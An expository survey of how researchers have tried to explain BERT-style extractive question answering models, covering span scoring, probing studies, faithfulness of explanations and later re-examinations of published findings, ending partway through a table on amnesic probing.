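# Explainability methods for BERT-style question answering models and how well their published results hold up

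## Question answering with BERT and what an explanation of it claims

In extractive question answering, a system answers a question by choosing a span of words from a given passage. BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, scored close to humans on the best-known test of this task. From 2019 on, other researchers tried to explain how BERT and related models find their answers. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal vectors, scored the contribution of each word, read the model's attention weights, deleted words from the passage, and built models that select their evidence before answering. Judging their findings requires knowing something about what the model computes and what an explanation claims about that computation.

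Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for a software library that computes such word scores, works through a small example. The question is "What is important to us?" and the passage is the single sentence "It is important to us to include, empower and support humans of all kinds." The model correctly marks "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds" as the answer.

### From text to hidden states

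BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Most words in the example are one token each, but "empower" splits into "em" and "##power", where the two hash signs mark a continuation. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) packs the question and passage into one sequence. A classification token (CLS) comes first, then the question, a separator token (SEP), the passage, and a second separator. The example has 26 tokens, numbered from 0 to 25. The question occupies positions 1 to 6, the passage positions 8 to 24, and the correct answer positions 13 to 23.

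Each token enters the network as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position, and one for its segment (question or passage). The two occurrences of "important", at positions 3 and 10, share a token vector but have different position and segment vectors, so the network can distinguish them from the start.

The sum then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which update a token's vector by mixing in information from all the tokens in the sequence. The attention weights are the shares in this mixture, and they add up to 1 for each token being updated. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The result is the token's hidden state, which is the input to the next layer. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, hidden states of 768 numbers, and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24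 layers with 16 heads each, hidden states of 1,024 numbers, and 340 million parameters. Even for the short example, BERT-base produces 312 hidden states and more than 97,000 attention weights, so nobody can tell how it reached its answer just by inspecting them.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, BERT learns from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask token, and adjusts the network to predict the originals. The network also learns to predict whether one passage follows another. In fine-tuning, researchers train all the parameters further on questions with known answers.

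Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so the hidden state of "to" at position 13 can carry information about "kinds" ten tokens later. Devlin and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing two versions of BERT-base, both without the next-sentence task, one of which could attend only to the left. The left-only version had an F1 score of 77.8 on SQuAD, the benchmark described below, compared with 87.9 for the version with attention in both directions.

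### The span head

The last part of the model, the span head, is very small. Fine-tuning adds only two new vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E, each as long as a hidden state. If Tᵢ is the final hidden state of token i, the probability that the answer starts there is

P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

The dot product S · Tᵢ is the token's score, and the rest of the formula (a softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The same formula with E in place of S gives the end probabilities. In the tutorial's run, the start probability of "to" at position 13 is 0.72 and the end probability of "kinds" is 0.73. The following table uses invented scores that produce those two probabilities.

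| Token (position) | Start score | Start probability | End score | End probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to (11) | 2.5 | 0.06 | −1.3 | below 0.01 |
| to (13) | 5.0 | 0.72 | −1.3 | below 0.01 |
| include (14) | 3.8 | 0.22 | −1.3 | below 0.01 |
| humans (20) | −3.1 | below 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.24 |
| kinds (23) | −3.1 | below 0.01 | 5.2 | 0.73 |
| each of the other 21 | −3.1 | below 0.01 | −1.3 | below 0.01 |

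A span's score is the start score of its first token plus the end score of its last token, and the model outputs the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Here "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds" scores 5.0 + 5.2 = 10.2. The shorter span that stops at "humans" scores 9.1, and the one that begins at "include" scores 9.0.

Some questions have no answer in the passage. To handle these, Devlin and colleagues let the CLS token stand for "no answer" and add its start and end scores. The model gives a span only if the best span's score exceeds that sum by more than a threshold, which they tune on held-out data. With the invented scores, the sum is −4.4, far below the best span's 10.2.

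An explanation of an extractive answer has to account for two numbers, the start score and the end score, and the words that raise one may not raise the other.

### Datasets and scores

Most of the studies use SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For version 1, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced version 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, although it contains a plausible-looking answer.

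*DuoRC* (Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of questions about film plots. Each plot has a shorter version from Wikipedia and a longer one from IMDb. In the SelfRC part, the question and answer come from the same version, while in ParaphraseRC the question comes from the shorter version and the answer from the longer one. Crowdworkers wrote about 30% of the SelfRC answers in their own words, so a span head may not be able to reproduce them.

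*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers also marked the sentences needed for each answer, called "supporting facts". In the version that the explanation studies use, each question comes with the two relevant paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones.

The bAbI tasks of Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, are the most artificial of the group. A simulation generates short stories for 20 kinds of reasoning. If a story says that Mary travelled to the office, the answer to "Where is Mary?" is the single word "office".

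Question answering models are usually scored on exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. If the model had stopped at "humans" in the running example, all six of its words would be in the nine-word reference answer. Precision would then be 6/6, recall 6/9 and F1 0.80, while exact match would be zero. When a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 is used. On an unanswerable question, the model gets full marks for abstaining and zero for giving any answer.

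BERT-base reached an F1 of 88.5 on the development set of SQuAD 1.1. The best combination of BERT-large models reached 93.2 on the test set, above the human score of 91.2 that Devlin and colleagues list. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT-large scored 83.1, below the human score of 89.5. On some of the datasets used in explanation studies, however, the model being explained often answers wrongly. Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, report an F1 of 88.73 for BERT-base on SQuAD but 54.80 on SelfRC. van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, report 87.9 on SQuAD but 56.8 on HotpotQA, even after dropping the yes/no questions and cutting the number of irrelevant facts to fit BERT's limit of 512 tokens. For bAbI, they replaced the span head with a classifier over possible answers.

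### Where encoder models answer questions now

Large generative models do most question answering in 2026, but the older family of encoders, which includes BERT, is still very widely used. Encoders turn text into vectors and do not generate text. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), the announcement of an updated encoder called ModernBERT, put the original BERT at more than 68 million downloads a month. Much of this use is in retrieval, where an encoder finds the passages that a generative model uses to compose its answer. ModernBERT takes in 8,192 tokens at once (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024) and has no segment vectors.

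Encoders still mark answers directly where users want the exact words of a source. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers queries about research papers only with verbatim spans, so that it cannot invent text. Their 150-million-parameter ModernBERT reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model they tried. However, the benchmark is small (100 query-text pairs from 20 queries), and the encoder was trained on labels produced by a large language model. Encoders are still used for this task partly because a generative model has no built-in way to refer to a part of its input, as Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) point out in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, so extracting spans from one requires workarounds in the prompt.

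That advantage does not carry over to every task. *Causal Connections* (Gautam, Hamotskyi and Hänig, 2026) compared models on extracting causes and effects from financial reports, with a language model grading the answers from 1 to 5. On the English test, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini scored 4.81 and multilingual BERT scored 3.98. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also a generative model, scored only 4.02. BERT and RoBERTa, a variant with revised pretraining, are also used in specialised systems for less-served languages, such as the one in *Tourism Question Answer System in Indian Language using Domain-Adapted Foundation Models* (2025).

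The systems built by Recski et al. and Gautam et al. label every token as inside or outside the answer and have no start or end vectors. Explanation methods built around start and end scores need some adapting before they apply to such models.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The Captum tutorial explains its example with Integrated Gradients, which scores each token's contribution to a prediction. For the answer's start position, the tutorial interprets the scores as showing that the model focuses on the question, especially "what" and "important", and to a lesser extent on "to us" in the passage. For the end position, it points to "kinds". This looks sensible, and a reader will probably conclude that the model matched the question's wording to the passage and took the words that follow.

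Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a model has learned to answer any question beginning with "what" by marking the longest phrase that could serve as an answer. Given the same passage, it would return the same span for "What is important to us?" and "What is forbidden to us?". The word "important" would not affect its answer, so a highlight on that word would be unfaithful, but just as convincing as if the model had used it.

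Such rules can work on SQuAD 1.1 because every question in it has an answer. As Rajpurkar and colleagues observed when they introduced unanswerable questions, a model only needs to pick the span that seems most related to the question and doesn't have to check that the passage supports it.

A second analysis in the tutorial hints at how little a highlight's appearance reveals about the model. It splits the input vectors into their token, segment and position parts and changes the baseline input, the "no information" reference point from which the method starts. The five highest token scores for the same start position now belong to "it", the comma, the question's "important", the "to" at position 13 and the question's "us". "What" is no longer among them. Most people would find the earlier list more convincing, but their preference isn't evidence about the model. The two analyses measure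 somewhat different things, and only further tests could show which better describes the model's computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need an explanation. They also rule out human-marked correct answers, because these record what a model ought to use. On this view, the supporting facts that people marked in HotpotQA cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Yang and colleagues proposed testing a model's explainability by comparing the facts it selects with the marked ones, but a model could select the right sentences and still compute its answer from something else.

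A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful to the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and do better at their task, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. Researchers apply post hoc methods to a model that is already trained. These methods include Integrated Gradients and probes, which are small classifiers that test what information the hidden states contain. An intrinsic explanation is one that the model is built to produce as part of answering, as when it first selects a few sentences and then answers from those alone. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the faithfulness of intrinsic explanations as a claim that needs the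 same tests as any other. Their example is attention, which many researchers took to be inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on it.

They also doubt that a simple verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is very useful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. For example, a method might be good enough for short factual questions but useless for questions that require combining information from two paragraphs.

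### Four ways to check a finding

Studies of BERT usually go beyond single highlights to make general claims. For example, Ramnath and colleagues concluded that the early layers relate the question to the passage and the later layers put more weight on the answer and the words around it. Other researchers can check such a claim in four ways, each of which guards against a different kind of error.

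The most direct way to check a published result is to reproduce it by running the same analysis again with the same kind of data and method. This can expose programming mistakes and choices the original paper didn't report. But if the method itself is misleading, the reproduction will be misleading too.

Researchers can also run the analysis on other seeds, models or datasets. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of the span head. These choices can matter a good deal. Devlin and colleagues found fine-tuning of BERT-large unstable on some small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the best model. If a pattern appears under only one seed, it describes only that trained network. Van Aken and colleagues went beyond BERT with preliminary tests on a small GPT-2, which is a generative model.

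One control for the measuring method is to compute the highlights for a network with random weights. If "important" is still highlighted, the highlight reflects something about the sentence or the method and is not evidence of what the model learned. Likewise, a probe's success is not evidence of what the model learned if the probe finds the supporting facts just as easily in the hidden states of an untrained network.

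An intervention changes the input or the model and compares the result with what the explanation implies. In the running example, one could replace "important" with "forbidden" in the question, or switch off an attention head that supposedly links the two occurrences of "important", and see whether the start and end scores change. Of the four checks, this one tests cause and effect most directly, but an edited input may be unlike anything in the training data. The answer may then change mainly because the text is unusual, not because the word is missing. Even the mask token, which seems a natural way to blank out a word, occurs in pretraining but never in fine-tuning.

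## Probing and plotting hidden states

Van Aken and colleagues studied hidden states because of the doubts about attention as an explanation. Researchers can follow a word's vector through the network and see which other words' vectors it comes to resemble. They asked whether BERT answers a question in steps, whether particular layers carry out particular steps, how fine-tuning changes the hidden states, and whether the hidden states show why an answer is wrong. They looked for the steps in plots, then used probes to test what they saw.

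### How the plots and probes work

The probing results come from BERT-base models fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1 and on bAbI, and from a BERT-large model fine-tuned on HotpotQA. For the plots, van Aken and colleagues randomly picked test questions, some that the model answered correctly and some that it didn't, and collected the hidden states after each layer. A hidden state has too many dimensions to plot directly, so they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted each token by its coordinates along the top two directions, with a separate plot for each layer.

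Two tokens can sit side by side on such a map and still be far apart in the full space. To check the maps, the researchers ran k-means, which divides the full vectors into k groups around k central points, and the groups matched the clusters on the maps. This check is fairly weak because k-means returns k groups whether or not the data contain any, and the researchers set k to the number of clusters they had already seen. They had also tried two other ways of flattening the vectors and kept PCA because it gave the most distinct clusters.

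The probes follow a procedure called edge probing, which Ian Tenney and other researchers had published shortly before. In the running example, "What is important to us?", a probe might have to decide whether the two occurrences of "us" refer to the same people. The model processes the text, and the probe receives only the hidden states of those two words from one layer. If a labelled item spans several tokens, such as "em" and "##power", a pooling step first combines their hidden states into one vector of fixed length. A small two-layer neural network then assigns a probability to each possible label. Training on many labelled examples adjusts this network but leaves BERT unchanged. Van Aken and colleagues trained such a probe on each layer for each of five tasks.

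| Probing task | What the probe has to decide | Source of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Which of 18 categories a name belongs to | OntoNotes, an annotated text collection |
| Coreference | Whether two mentions refer to the same thing | OntoNotes |
| Relations | Which of nine directional relations links two entities | English web text |
| Question type | What kind of thing a question asks for, such as a person, place or number | TREC-10, a set of questions |
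| Supporting facts | Whether a sentence is needed to answer the question | The dataset used for fine-tuning |

SQuAD has no labels for supporting facts, so they treated the sentence containing the answer as the supporting fact and dropped one-sentence passages. They scored the probes by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. For comparison, they also probed the pretrained models before fine-tuning.

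### The four phases

Van Aken and colleagues saw the same four phases on the maps for all three datasets. They illustrated the phases with a SQuAD question, "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", whose answer is "detention", and a bAbI question, "What is Emily afraid of?". The bAbI story includes the facts that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats.

In the early layers, tokens group by topic, which the researchers call semantic clustering. The SQuAD map for the second layer has one cluster of school words and another of countries, much as in older systems that gave each word a single fixed vector. In the middle layers, during the entity matching phase, tokens group by their relations in the particular passage. "Detention" groups with "schools" and the names of the countries that practise it, and "Emily" groups with "wolf".

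In the next phase, question-fact matching, the question's tokens move into the same region as the sentence that answers it. In the bAbI example, they move near "Wolves are afraid of cats" but not near the other necessary fact, that Emily is a wolf. In the last layers, during answer extraction, most of these clusters break up and the answer token separates from the rest, sometimes along with a few other candidate answers.

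The probe results partly fit this account. Scores for named entities rise first, those for coreference and relations peak later, and the supporting-facts probe does best in the higher layers for SQuAD and bAbI. In the last layers the general language scores fall, most clearly in the HotpotQA model, and van Aken and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors have become specialised for marking the answer. But none of the five probes tests answer extraction directly, so the evidence for that phase is the maps plus the decline of other abilities. The evidence for semantic clustering is also indirect, since low probe scores in the early layers do not show that the tokens had grouped by topic.

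Another limit is that the phases are based on chosen examples. The paper presents two samples as representative, with more in a supplement, and does not report how many questions went through all four phases or in which layers. The boundaries between phases are also loose, since the researchers stress that the phases overlap and some samples showed question-fact matching in lower layers. They compare the phases to human reasoning, although people read in sequence and BERT processes the whole passage at once.

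The supporting-facts probe does worst on HotpotQA, where choosing the right facts matters most. Its scores stay low and differ little from those of the model without fine-tuning. According to a footnote, the probe always predicts the majority class in the first five layers, which gives decent accuracy without solving the task. If 80% of the sentences were irrelevant, for example, a probe that labelled every sentence irrelevant would be right 80% of the time, with an F1 of 0.89 for "irrelevant", zero for "relevant" and a macro F1 of 0.44. Scores at such a level don't show what the first five layers contain.

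Van Aken and colleagues conclude that BERT does poorly on HotpotQA because it fails to identify the supporting facts. Their probe is weaker evidence for this than another of their experiments, in which a model trained and tested on the supporting facts alone had an F1 of 80.4, compared with 56.8 when irrelevant facts were mixed in. Shorter passages are easier for other reasons too, but this experiment at least changes the input and measures the effect on answers.

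The researchers also plotted hidden states from a small GPT-2. In most layers, the first token was so far from all the others that they had to leave it out of the plots. In the last layer, the question and a supporting fact were again separate from the rest of the text, but so was a similar, irrelevant sentence, and the answer "cats" stayed close to the other words in its sentence. The researchers took this as a sign that their analysis extends beyond BERT, though the result is better evidence for question-fact matching than for answer extraction.

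The maps later became a public tool, which van Aken and Löser (2020) present in *VisBERT* as a way to watch hidden states change from layer to layer and to look for a model's shortcomings. A single example can be useful for this, because a developer who notices an odd cluster can then test it. General claims about how BERT answers questions need more evidence than one example, and other researchers have since tested several of them.

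### What fine-tuning changes

Van Aken and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the probe scores for named entities, coreference and relations. They concluded that the model had already acquired these abilities in pretraining and that it forgets little during fine-tuning.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, examined the same claim with more controls. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD 1.1, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words). Their SQuAD model reached an F1 of 89.2. They then ran eight edge probes on that model, the original pretrained model, and a BERT with random weights. The following table gives the F1 scores for five of the eight probes, computed from the differences they report.

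| Probe | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned on SQuAD | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 96.2 | 95.2 | 86.2 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | 94.9 | 89.6 |
| Relations | 79.5 | 79.1 | 39.0 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | 90.0 | 77.8 |
| Dependencies | 95.5 | 93.0 | 77.3 |

Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered scores by less than one point on the three tasks that van Aken and colleagues had used, and by at most 2.9 points on any task. Repeating the fine-tuning with another seed changed the scores by about 0.7 points. So the finding holds up, although scores fell somewhat more for grammar than for meaning.

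The last column of the table shows that probes on a network that has learned nothing still reach an F1 of 86 for named entities and almost 90 for coreference. Most of the score on these two tasks must therefore come from the identity of the words and from the probe's own training. Only the relations probe depends heavily on what BERT learned. Van Aken and colleagues did not run this comparison, so a high named-entity or coreference score in their curves is hard to interpret by itself.

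Merchant and colleagues also measured, without a probe, how much fine-tuning changed the hidden states. For 5,000 tokens, they computed the similarity between each pair of hidden states in the pretrained model and again in the fine-tuned model, then correlated the two sets. If fine-tuning had not changed these similarities, the correlation would be 1. The model fine-tuned on SQuAD stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply.

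To test whether those changes matter for answering questions, they froze the lower layers at their pretrained values and fine-tuned the rest. SQuAD performance dropped significantly only when they fine-tuned three or fewer layers. In a separate test, they removed the upper layers, and a model with only five layers did about as well as the full twelve-layer model. This makes it less likely that the four phases are tied to particular layers. Apparently, either BERT can go through all four in less than half its usual depth, or SQuAD doesn't require all of them.

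Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning on SQuAD changed the hidden states of SQuAD questions and passages much more than those of ordinary Wikipedia sentences. Both teams ran their language probes mostly on text from other collections, so although the two studies agree, their probes may understate how much fine-tuning changes the same information while the model is answering a question.

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) reached a compatible result on five tasks. Fine-tuning pushed examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved their original arrangement.

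Other studies had shown that fine-tuned models often rely on crude cues such as word overlap, even though their vectors still contain the grammatical information. Merchant and colleagues suggest that the models may retain this information without always using it to make predictions, a conclusion that van Aken and colleagues do not draw.

### Whether wrong answers show in the vectors

Van Aken and colleagues, again relying on examples, describe two kinds of wrong answer. When the model is fairly confident, the phases look normal but centre on the wrong answer. In one SQuAD example, the question's tokens moved towards the wrong sentence, and the model answered "lectures". They report that the mismatch was visible in early layers. When confidence is low, most tokens stay in a single cluster throughout, or remain grouped by topic even in late layers.

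Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, turned part of this into a measurement. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT, on either the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 or SubjQA, a dataset of questions about opinions in reviews of books, hotels, restaurants and so on. Their maps also showed correct answers separated from the rest of the passage, as did maps for standard BERT. They describe this as a replication of van Aken's SQuAD finding. Like the original, it relies on looking at examples, and it covers only answer extraction.

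They measure the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of the answer's tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The answer in the running example has 11 tokens, so the average is taken over 55 pairs. If the tokens of a correct answer separate from the passage as a tight group, this average should be higher for right predictions than for wrong ones.

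In the upper layers, right answers had higher similarity than wrong ones. On the SQuAD test set, the difference was 0.09 in layer 5 and 0.10 in layer 6, but only about 0.02 to 0.03, and statistically insignificant, in layers 1 to 4. On SubjQA, wrong answers had slightly higher similarity in the first two layers, but a clear difference of 0.11 in favor of right answers appeared in layer 4 and later grew to 0.13. Right and wrong answers therefore do differ in the hidden states, but on this measure the difference appears in the second half of the network, not in "even early layers" as van Aken and colleagues claimed.

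The two claims are about slightly different things, because a question that matches the wrong sentence in an early layer would not necessarily affect how similar the answer's tokens are to each other. The measure also needs at least two answer tokens, so it could not apply to "detention" or "cats", the answers in van Aken's illustrations. And the comparison does not control for answer length, which might affect the similarity on its own.

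Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a small classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. They compared it with a heuristic based mainly on the answer's length and its word overlap with the question, plus one similarity score from the last layer. The figures below are macro F1 scores on the test sets.

| Information given to the classifier | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the more common verdict) | 45.7 | 42.1 |
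| Heuristic | 87.2 | 61.9 |
| Answer similarity in each layer | 49.2 | 69.4 |
| Best combination of the two | 88.4 | 76.4 |

On SQuAD, the similarities alone are barely better than a constant guess, and adding them to the heuristic gains about one point. On SubjQA, they beat the heuristic and improve it considerably when added to it. The paper's headline result is 91.37% accuracy on SQuAD, but the macro F1 of the constant guess implies that about 84% of the test answers had the same verdict, so a classifier could reach 84% accuracy by always giving that verdict.

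Higher scores in the paper, up to 90.5 on SubjQA, come from a version that is given the correctness of each answer as input and serves only as a ceiling. The method's practical use is also in some doubt, because the paper describes its plotted similarities as those within the true answer span, which is unknown when a system is in use. The study supports a modest version of van Aken's claim, namely that the upper layers of BERT-style models contain some information about whether an answer is right. How much this adds to simpler signs of correctness depends on the dataset.

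### Whether the layers form a pipeline

The order of the phases resembles older language software, in which one program labelled parts of speech, another worked out the grammar, and later ones handled meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) had argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow this order on average, from parts of speech through parsing, named entities and semantic roles to coreference, though individual sentences can depart from it. Van Aken and colleagues found that named entities came before coreference and relations, and described their phases as related to the traditional pipeline.

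*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examines Tenney's results. For one of Tenney's main measures, a probe is given access to layer 1, then to layers 1 and 2, and so on, to see how much each added layer improves its score. The average layer number, weighted by these improvements, is the task's "expected layer". The tasks' expected layers have a correlation of 0.93 with the pipeline order.

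But the expected layer is an average, and it can mislead. If a task's improvements are split equally among the first four layers, its expected layer is 2.5. If they are split equally among all 24 layers of BERT-large, it is 12.5, even though the middle layers contribute no more than the others. Niu and colleagues found that the improvement peaked within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. The tasks that supposedly come late were mainly those whose improvements were spread most evenly. Niu and colleagues concluded that the data fit a pipeline no better than they fit a model that processes different kinds of information in parallel across all its layers.

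They also re-examined a study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which had placed surface features such as sentence length in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They compared each task's best layer with its place in this supposed order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.60, but it fell to 0.27 without the surface tasks. Some differences between layers were also tiny. Scores for verb tense differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between a middle layer and a top layer.

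Finally, Niu and colleagues built a probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each layer and each token for every sentence. They ran it on pretrained BERT-base for ten tasks, with 20 seeds and 30 rounds of training each. Tau was 0.50 for the whole order and only 0.13 for syntax against meaning. The favoured layer varied widely between sentences and seeds. On the task of spotting two swapped words, the standard deviation across sentences was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another. The favoured tokens were much steadier. For example, the probe weighted the verb for tense and the CLS token for sentence length.

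GridLoc treats the probe's attention weights as a measure of importance, but whether attention can be read that way is disputed. Niu and colleagues also did not study question answering. Their tasks do not include supporting facts, so their work does not test whether question-fact matching happens in late layers. Their results do undermine the inference from "this probe peaks in layer 8" to "layer 8 performs this step", especially when the curve is fairly flat and comes from one training run. Ramnath and colleagues, using a gradient-based method, even assign question-passage interaction to the initial layers rather than the late ones.

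### What a successful probe shows

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags, their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "important" might be labelled a plural noun wherever it occurs. No language model could have learned these tags in pretraining, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising its tag.

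Hewitt and Liang (2019) defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Their experiments used ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT.

| Probe and hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with only 10 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
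| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the neural network score almost the same on the real task, 97.2% and 97.3%. But the network also predicted 92.8% of the meaningless labels correctly, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. The probes in van Aken's study were similar small neural networks, and the paper reports no control task for them.

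The table also shows why comparing layers is risky. For parts of speech, ELMo's layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 but clearly lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to recover from layer 1, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. The same could happen in BERT, and a curve that rises or falls across the layers would then partly reflect how easy the words are to recognise.

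For supporting facts, the more likely shortcut is a sentence's position. Van Aken and colleagues found that tokens in layer 7 of the SQuAD model still clustered by the sentence they came from. If sentences in some positions contain the answer more often than others, a probe could do well from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in large generative models. The researchers trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would help a model solve a task when patched into it. Because states from early positions succeed more often, they also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is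 1. Shuffling supporting-fact labels among sentences in the same position would test van Aken's probe in the same way.

Control tasks have critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method scored 74.5% on the random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that random labels do not guarantee that the hidden states are useless for the control task, so a high control score does not always come from the probe itself. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should report a probe's accuracy and complexity together, because either one alone is easy to game.

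Even so, the method is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random part-of-speech tags to separate what the models encode from what the probe memorises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even when a probe passes every control and the hidden states do contain the information, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models on data in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help these models with the task. They also trained models on the same amount of ordinary data. For one type of model,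 a probe for tense reached 82.8% accuracy on the version trained only with past-tense verbs and 82.9% on the version trained on ordinary data, where chance was 50%.

Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial task with strings of letters, the models even encoded the presence of a randomly inserted letter that did not affect the answer.

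These models were much simpler than BERT, and the researchers left transformers for later work. But the argument applies at least as strongly to a model with extensive pretraining. BERT encodes named entities before it is fine-tuned on SQuAD, so finding them afterwards does not show that it needs them to answer the questions.

Defenders of probing have several arguments. Ravichander and colleagues themselves think probes remain useful when people want to reuse a model's vectors for another purpose, since it then doesn't matter how the information got there. They also consider a failed probe more informative than a successful one, because a model can hardly use information its vectors lack. Niu and colleagues argue that researchers can keep looking for structure in BERT despite the dispute over what probe accuracy means, as long as they use statistical tests to check the patterns they find.

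Comparisons between models are also stronger evidence than single scores. Van Aken and colleagues found that fine-tuning on SQuAD improved the question-type probe's performance from layer 5 onwards, while fine-tuning on bAbI worsened it. The probe's design was the same in both cases, so the difference probably reflects the training. This makes sense because a SQuAD model has to distinguish requests for dates from requests for names, whereas bAbI answers follow from fixed sentence patterns. The comparison is perhaps the paper's best probing evidence that a model learned something because its task required it. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA brought no improvement, possibly because BERT-large already encoded question types well.

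The most direct reply is to remove the information and see how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT-base in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states, then removed the components of the vectors along the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than guess the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

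Removing any directions from the vectors might hurt predictions, so they compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. The table shows results for text without mask tokens, where BERT predicts 94% of the words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
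| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

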